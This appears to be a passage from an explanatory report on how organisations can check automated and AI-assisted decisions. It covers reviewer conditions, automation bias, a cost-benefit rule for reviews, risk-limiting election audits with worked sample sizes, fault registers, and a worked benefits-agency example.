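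So far the company has seen no obvious damage. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to fix a bug soon after an AI-written change than to add a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures can miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. Reversals also depend on somebody noticing a fault, and fewer people were reading the code. The company adopted AI tools enthusiastically and had unlimited budgets for them, so other companies may not see the same growth.

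Although the amount of work changed, reviewers did not seem to treat AI-written changes more casually than others. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared once the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people caused it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early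 2024 to below 30%.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a program gives a benefits official a list of people it flags for suspected fraud. If she sees only a name and a risk score, she has nothing to compare the score with. She needs information from outside the program, such as payslips or a phone call to the employer, and it helps if she forms a view before she sees the score. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* had people interpret X-ray images before they saw the AI's opinion. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, so deciding first does not protect everyone equally.

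A second program can also point her to the cases that need attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's help, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of its recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. Their diagnostic scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors', though the true benefit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because AI models tend to make the same mistakes, a green light is weaker evidence than an employer's wage record.

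The official also needs enough time. If a proper check takes 20 minutes and she has 100 files to finish in an eight-hour day, she has less than five minutes for each, so most will not get a proper check, whatever the policy requires. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which a local lawyer received a brief with invented citations at the last minute, and it was filed under his name without his review. A judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two. When there isn't time to check every file, the office has to choose which ones to check.

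A reviewer must be able to overrule the program without harming herself. If accepting a result takes one click and rejecting it takes a form, a supervisor's signature and an awkward conversation about targets, she will accept doubtful results. The Allegheny staff overruled wrong scores even though they needed approval, so some extra work is tolerable. Asking for a short reason whether she accepts or rejects a result would be fairer, because accusing someone, perhaps wrongly, deserves at least as much explanation as dropping an accusation.

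Finally, she needs to find out when she was wrong. From appeals, she learns about only those wrongly accused people who had the time and confidence to appeal, and nothing about fraud she missed. Michigan's staff learned how bad their findings were only when the agency reopened the files. A general warning may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told that an AI system could make mistakes reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of those who had not been told. But noticing that a system makes mistakes is easier than identifying which file is wrong. An office could add a few files with known errors to her pile each month and tell her the same day which ones she had missed.

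## Deciding how much to check and who does it

An office that plants known errors in a reviewer's files learns what share of errors she catches, and can use that figure to decide which results are worth reviewing. That decision is one of six steps in designing the checks on an automated system:

1. State the harm that a wrong result could do, and to whom.
2. Go through the six links (method, code, version and settings, input data, operation, and reading of the output) and find those for which nobody has evidence.
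3. Choose a check for each of those links.
4. Set the share of results that people will review.
5. Name the person who can stop the system, and the conditions under which they must.
6. Give the people affected a way to contest a result.

Starting with step 4 can leave errors undetected, even though a share of results to check is easy to promise. For example, a laboratory that has two analysts review every DNA report will not discover that its frequency table is wrong if both analysts use that table.

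Step 1 sometimes shows that limiting what a result can do is easier than checking it more. PROBabLE Futures describes a case in Ohio in which Cleveland police used a facial recognition match to get a search warrant and found what they believed was the murder weapon. The judge compared the match to an anonymous informant's statement and did not consider it enough to justify a search, and the prosecution could not use the evidence from the search. If police treat a match only as a tip, they need other evidence before they act, and a wrong match does less damage.

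### When a review is worth its cost

For losses of money, a simple rule settles whether to review a result. Review it if

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of the review.

Suppose an insurer's program gets 0.5% of payouts wrong, at an average cost to the customer of $2,000. Each review costs $5, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. A review then prevents an average loss of 0.005 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $6, so it is just worth doing. If reviewers catch only 40% of the errors, a review prevents an average loss of $4 and is not worth doing. An insurer that assumed its reviewers caught every error would estimate the benefit at $10 and not realize that, at the 40% rate, the reviews cost more than they saved.

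The rule leaves out the harm reviewers do when they change a correct result. If they wrongly change 1 correct payout in 1,000, and the average loss is the same, each review causes $1.99 of harm on average. The net benefit falls from $6 to $4.01, which is less than the review costs.

### Flagged cases and a random sample of the rest

Suppose the insurer flags unusual claims, and the flagged 10% contain 80% of the errors. Out of 100,000 claims, 500 are wrong, with 400 among the 10,000 flagged claims and 100 among the other 90,000. The error rate among flagged claims is 4%, so reviewing one is worth 0.04 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $48. Reviewing an unflagged claim is worth only $1.33, so the insurer should review every flagged claim.

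Errors in real systems can be even more concentrated. After Georgia's primary election in May 2026, a company used separate software to read images of the ballots and compared its readings with the official count. According to Enhanced Voting's *Ballot Image Audit Report* (2026), 143 of the 159 discrepancies were on hand-marked ballots, which made up only 2% of the 2.08 million ballots. Touch-screen machines had printed the other 98%.

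Under the rule, the insurer should not review any unflagged claims, since $1.33 is less than $5. But if it reviews only flagged claims, every error it finds will be in a flagged claim, and the flag will seem to catch every error. It also won't notice if a software update introduces a new fault into ordinary claims.

A random sample of the unflagged claims deals with both problems. A sample of 3,000 should contain about three errors, of which the insurer's reviewers will find two. If they find ten, the unflagged claims probably contain about 500 errors instead of 100, and the insurer needs a better flag. The sample costs $15,000 and directly prevents about $4,000 of losses, so the insurer spends a net $11,000 to learn whether the flag works.

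### Losses that do not fit the formula

Using the formula means setting a price for each error, and no price for a wrongful conviction is defensible. Suppose the price is $1 million and a program wrongly implicates one defendant in a million. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, the formula justifies spending at most 60 cents to check each case. A government that followed it would knowingly let an innocent person go to prison to save the cost of a check. That person would have no say in the price and get none of the savings.

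For decisions about prison, deportation or taking a child into care, it seems better to set a minimum check that everybody gets, however rare errors are. The formula can still help decide where to check more than that. Financial losses need some caution too, because Horizon's false cash shortfalls led to prison sentences.

### Checking an election without trusting the software

Elections have the best-developed method for checking results without checking the software. *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) calls a voting system software-independent if an undetected error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. This definition allows the software to contain errors and requires only that somebody could find evidence of a wrong outcome.

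*On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) suggests applying the definition by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace any of the software. If the adversary could change who wins without any risk of detection, the system depends on its software. A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test, while a scanner that counts paper ballots passes because people can count the paper by hand. Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the outcome without rerunning the election, which paper ballots usually allow.

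Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system." He considers several alternatives and finds them insufficient. Officials can run test votes on election day, but malicious code might detect a test and work correctly during it. They can confirm that a machine runs the certified version, but that version may contain errors. If officials insist on a system that depends on its software, Rivest thinks the manufacturer should publish the source code and formally prove that it is correct.

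Paper ballots help verify a machine count only if somebody checks them. In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare randomly chosen ballots with the machine's results until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won or have counted every ballot. As Stark (2023) explains, the audit never changes a correct outcome. If the outcome is wrong, the chance that the audit fails to correct it is at most the risk limit, which is often 5%.

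### How many ballots to check

In November 2026 Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit, which covered the US Senate race. According to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026), the Democrat James Talarico had beaten the Republican Ken Paxton by nearly 1.2 million votes, with about 10 million ballots cast.

Suppose auditors can draw single ballots at random and compare each with the machine's record of that ballot. One wrong record can change the lead by at most two votes, by giving Talarico a vote that belonged to Paxton. If Talarico did not really win, at least 600,000 records must be wrong, which is 6% of the total. The chance that *n* randomly drawn ballots all match their records is then at most 0.94ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 49 ballots.

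The formula in *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* adds a safety factor, γ, slightly above 1. If the auditors find no errors, they can stop when

(1 − 1/U)ⁿ ≤ risk limit, where U = 2γ ÷ (lead in votes ÷ ballots cast).

For Texas, with γ = 1.1, U is 2.2 ÷ 0.12 = 18.33 and the auditors need 54 ballots. The five extra ballots are worth drawing because without γ, a single ballot recorded for the winner but cast for the loser would force a full hand count. With γ, that error multiplies the left side of the formula by 11, and the auditors can make up for it by drawing more ballots. An error that exaggerates the lead by only one vote, such as recording a vote for the loser as a blank, multiplies the left side by 1.83.

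| Lead as a share of ballots cast | Ballots needed with no errors | With one one-vote error | With one two-vote error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 54 | 65 | 97 |
| 1% | 658 | 791 | 1,184 |
| 0.3% | 2,196 | 2,640 | 3,953 |

The number of ballots cast matters only through the lead. A city with 100,000 ballots and a 12% lead would also need 54.

Samples this small require a separate machine record for each ballot. In July 2026 a board of three Republicans and three Democrats in Boulder County, Colorado, compared 289 of the county's roughly 100,000 ballots with the machine records and found no discrepancies, according to the county's *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026).

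Georgia instead compares totals for whole batches of ballots, which takes far more counting. The state's margin in the 2020 presidential election was 0.3%, and officials had to count all of the roughly 5 million ballots by hand, as the Georgia Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) describes. If they had had a record for every ballot, checking about 2,200 might have been enough. Stark calculates that a method he developed would have needed about 1,300 ballot cards for Georgia's 2022 audit, in which officials counted more than 231,000.

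Georgia's audit of the November 2026 election covered 20 contests at a risk limit of 5%. *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (Focal News, 2026) reports that auditors examined 1,050,204 ballots in 600 batches. They made 1,539,171 comparisons, each of one ballot in one contest, and 99.98% matched the reported results. Officials said the remaining differences were within the margin of error for a hand count.

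That explanation is plausible, because people make mistakes when they count. In Tarrant County, Texas, at least 50 paid workers counted by hand about 95,000 ballots from a state senate election in early 2026. The only errors they found were their own, according to Fort Worth Report's *Hand-counted audit of Senate runoff election draws scrutiny* (2026). The president of the local League of Women Voters objected to the expense, which the county did not disclose. Counting a sample is much cheaper. Wyoming's counties counted 5% of the ballots in certain races by hand in November 2026. The four counties whose costs appear in Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026) spent between about $70 and $500 each. In Campbell County, all ten discrepancies were the counters' mistakes.

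A fixed share such as Wyoming's is easy to explain but ignores the margin. In a town with 10,000 ballots and a 0.3% lead, 5% is 500 ballots, but the table calls for 2,196. Pennsylvania does both kinds of audit. To choose the batches for its risk-limiting audit in November 2026, ten officials rolled ten-sided dice on a livestream until they had a random 20-digit number, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026). Nobody tampering with a batch could have known in advance whether auditors would pick it.

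These audits assume that the paper ballots are right. Georgia's touch-screen machines print each voter's choices as text and as a QR code that the scanner reads. Someone counting the text by hand would notice if the code did not match it. But if the machine printed the wrong name and the voter did not check, the audit would confirm the wrong vote. Rivest assumes that enough voters check their printouts for someone to notice. CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026) reports that Georgia plans to replace the system.

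### Other fields and their paper ballots

NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group* lists the features of an auditable voting system, which include detecting and correcting errors, diagnosing faults, preserving records and supporting random samples. In other fields, the equivalent of a paper ballot would be a lasting record that a person can read and that the software did not produce.

| Result | Nearest equivalent of the paper ballot | Main weakness |
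|---|---|---|
| Stock in a warehouse | The goods on the shelves | A count shows today's stock, not last week's |
| Income for a benefits claim | Payslips and the employer's own records | People lose old payslips, and employers close |
| A case cited in a legal brief | The published judgment | It does not reveal relevant cases that the program missed |
| Breath-alcohol reading | A blood sample from about the same time | It is no use unless somebody took one |
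| DNA likelihood ratio | What remains of the sample | A second laboratory also needs software to interpret a mixture |
| Prediction that a prisoner will reoffend | None when the decision is made | If he stays in prison, nobody learns what he would have done |

Horizon branches had such a record only for the cash in the safe. Signed paper receipts for every delivery and payment would have let an auditor work out the expected cash separately.

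Elections are also easier to audit because the count only has to identify the right winner. In Georgia, about 300 comparisons (0.02%) did not match, too few to change any outcome. If a benefits agency made the same number of decisions with the same error rate, about 300 families would get the wrong amount. Checking a sample can show that the agency's total spending is about right, but it does not correct errors for families outside the sample. Being able to contest results therefore matters more for benefits than for vote counts.

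### What to do when a fault turns up

A fault register lists each known fault, which versions and results it affects, and whether it has been fixed. STRmix's makers publish one. Enhanced Voting sorted the 159 discrepancies in Georgia's May election by cause. Different decisions about how to read a ballot caused 74, a problem in exporting the machines' records caused 69, wrong settings caused 13, and mismatched marks caused 3. Nobody could have learned from an overall accuracy of 99.99% that the export needed fixing.

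The 69 export errors also show that the records used for checking can be wrong. PROBabLE Futures wants makers and users of software to disclose error reports, maintenance and update records, transaction logs and any remote access. A log must also let people find the original evidence. Election auditors use a ballot manifest for this, which IFES's *Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021) defines as a record of where and how officials have stored the ballots. Without it, auditors could not draw a proper random sample. A benefits agency needs a similar index linking each decision to the wage report it was based on.

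Once somebody confirms a fault, the operator has to find the earlier cases it affected and tell the people involved. Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist writing for the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, describes an IT failure at the courts service that affected more than 600 cases. The service did not tell the people involved, on the grounds that this would "cause more harm than good".

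That can be a fair reason when a fault changed nothing and a letter would only cause alarm. But the organisation that made the mistake should not be the only one to judge that. A better rule would be to rerun the affected cases with the corrected program, tell everyone whose result changes, and have an outsider review any decision not to tell the others. The Queensland laboratory recalculated its results in this way after it found the fault in STRmix.

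A stop condition sets in advance what will make the operator pause the system or extend the check. Risk-limiting audits have one built in, because auditors must keep drawing ballots until the risk is below the limit or they have counted every ballot. In 2020 this led Georgia to count every ballot in nine days. The result must also not take effect until the check is finished. Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws* notes that Georgia audits elections before certifying them and state law caps the risk limit at 6% in 2026 and 5% from 2028. Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, took nearly two years to stop its program's automatic fraud findings.

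### Who should do the checking

Whoever checks a system needs a reason to find errors, access to the evidence, and enough money for the work.

| Checker | Incentive | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Wants a product that works, but loses sales if faults become public | Full access to the code; often little to real cases | Low for each test, because it knows the system |
| User, such as an agency or laboratory | Wants reliable results, but also has past decisions to defend | Inputs, results and settings; often not the code | Staff time |
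| Regulator | Has a public duty, but may get blamed for what it approved | Whatever the law lets it demand | High at first, but shared among all users |
| Independent body | Wants a reputation for accuracy, but also wants more work from whoever pays | Whatever its contract allows | A fee |
| Opposing party | Strong reason to find errors, and none to report that the system works | Usually the least | High, and often falls on the person least able to pay |

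Vendors can test their software most cheaply, and separate calculations found most of the known faults in STRmix. But many vendors accept no responsibility if their software fails. Thimbleby gives the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that sold its software "as-is", without a warranty. The software crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024. A vendor that bears none of the loss has less reason to pay for more testing.

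Users may be more interested in proving that their system works than in finding its faults. The official who requested the full count in Tarrant County wrote that he wanted to show that the county's equipment was reliable. The count was still credible because people from both parties did the work. An agency that reviews its own results in private does not have this safeguard.

Thimbleby would require accredited people to certify that software is reliable, much as British cars must pass an annual roadworthiness test. PROBabLE Futures proposes a central regulator to accredit and monitor systems that produce evidence, with the closest scrutiny for complex probabilistic ones. Under either proposal, defendants would not each have to pay for the same tests. But software can change many times between annual tests, so a certificate would have to name the version it covers, and major changes would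 require a new certificate.

An independent body still depends on whoever pays its fees. VotingWorks, the non-profit organisation that ran Georgia's November audit, worked for the state official responsible for the election. Rolling dice in public, as Pennsylvania did, is one way to reduce this problem, because anyone can see that the organisers did not choose convenient batches.

Abebe and colleagues compare defence lawyers to "white hat hackers", who look for weaknesses in a computer system to expose them. Abebe and colleagues see defence lawyers as the only people in the US criminal justice system with a duty to probe the prosecution's evidence. Defence lawyers may need to do this before plea negotiations, because a defendant who pleads guilty never gets to test the evidence at trial.

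Opposing parties can also pay for checks that are very unlikely to change the result. After the November 2026 election in Kansas, a Libertarian candidate for the US Senate requested a recount in 60 precincts, although the winner led the runner-up by more than 60,000 votes. The recount cost $47,500 and gave the winner two more votes, according to KSAL's *November Election Certified Following Audits*. A foundation paid the fee, possibly in breach of election law.

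Boulder County's arrangement avoids many of these weaknesses. The state chose the ballots at random, the county supplied them, and representatives of both parties compared them with the records. DNA evidence could be checked similarly if the state paid for the tests, the laboratory supplied the program and the defence chose the samples. This arrangement would not satisfy everybody: the Republican on the board that certified Boulder's results still refused to sign, because of objections to state election policy unrelated to the count.

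### A benefits system from start to finish

In a hypothetical city, an agency helps 60,000 households with their rent. It plans to use a program that compares the income each household declared with the wages its employers report, and reduces the payment if income has risen. The agency expects the program to reduce 20,000 payments a year and recommend ending another 1,000.

The agency first estimates the harm from errors. A wrong reduction costs a family an estimated $900 on average before somebody corrects it, including late fees and loan interest. A family that wrongly loses the whole payment could lose its home, so the agency does not put a price on that error. A caseworker will investigate all 1,000 of these cases and speak to the family before deciding. The program is not allowed to accuse anybody of fraud.

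The agency then goes through the six links and chooses a check for each gap it finds.

| Link | What nobody has shown | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Method | How the program treats a month with five weekly paydays | A lawyer and a caseworker work through 50 cases from the written rules |
| Code | That it calculates correctly; only the vendor has tested it | An analyst recalculates 300 past cases in a spreadsheet |
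| Version and settings | That staff enter the new benefit rates correctly each April | Staff run ten cases with known answers after every change |
| Input data | That wage reports reach the right person's file | Caseworkers compare 300 reports with payslips |
| Operation | That the overnight run always finishes | Staff compare the number of households with the number of results each morning |
| Reading of the output | That staff don't take "income mismatch" to mean dishonesty | The agency changes the label and tests staff on sample files |

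To decide what share of reductions to review, the agency thoroughly checks 1,000 random reductions from a trial and finds that 20 are wrong, or 2%. It also plants errors and finds that caseworkers catch half of them in an ordinary review, which costs $12. Each wrong reduction causes a loss of $900, so reviewing every reduction would prevent an average loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $900 = $9 per case, which is less than the review costs.

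But 15 of the 20 errors involved someone who had just changed jobs or who shared a name with another person in the wage file. These cases make up 15% of reductions, so their error rate is about 10% and reviewing one is worth $45, compared with $2.65 for any other reduction. The agency will review all 3,000 job-change and shared-name cases a year. Because 15 out of 20 errors is weak evidence that these are the riskier cases, it will also review a random 1,000 of the other 17,000.

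This plan would still miss most of the roughly 400 wrong reductions a year. The flagged cases would include 300 of them, and caseworkers would catch 150. The agency therefore gives caseworkers recent payslips for the flagged cases. In a second test with planted errors, caseworkers catch 80%, which would mean catching 240 wrong reductions a year. Each review now costs $20 and is worth $72.

The head of casework can stop all reductions on the same day, without asking the vendor or the finance department, which benefits from the savings. She must stop them if the program gets one of the ten known cases wrong, if the morning counts differ, or if two successful complaints in a week have the same cause. While the program is off, families keep their old payments.

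Each family gets a letter before a reduction takes effect. The letter lists the employer, the month, the wages reported, and the payment with and without the reduction. A family can contest the reduction by phone, and its payment stays the same until a different caseworker decides. If the family has no payslip, the agency must get the record from the employer.

In June two bakery workers complain in the same week. The payroll company that handles their wages had sent May's report twice, and the program had added the two together. Neither case was flagged, because both workers had been in the same job for years. The head of casework stops the reductions that afternoon. The agency's log shows that 212 households had wages reported by the same company, and when staff rerun those cases without the duplicate, 180 payments go up. The agency repays those 180 households, writes to all 212 to explain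 what happened, and enters the fault in its register. Before the program restarts, the vendor changes it to reject a second wage report for the same job and month, and staff add a duplicate report to the test cases they run after every change.
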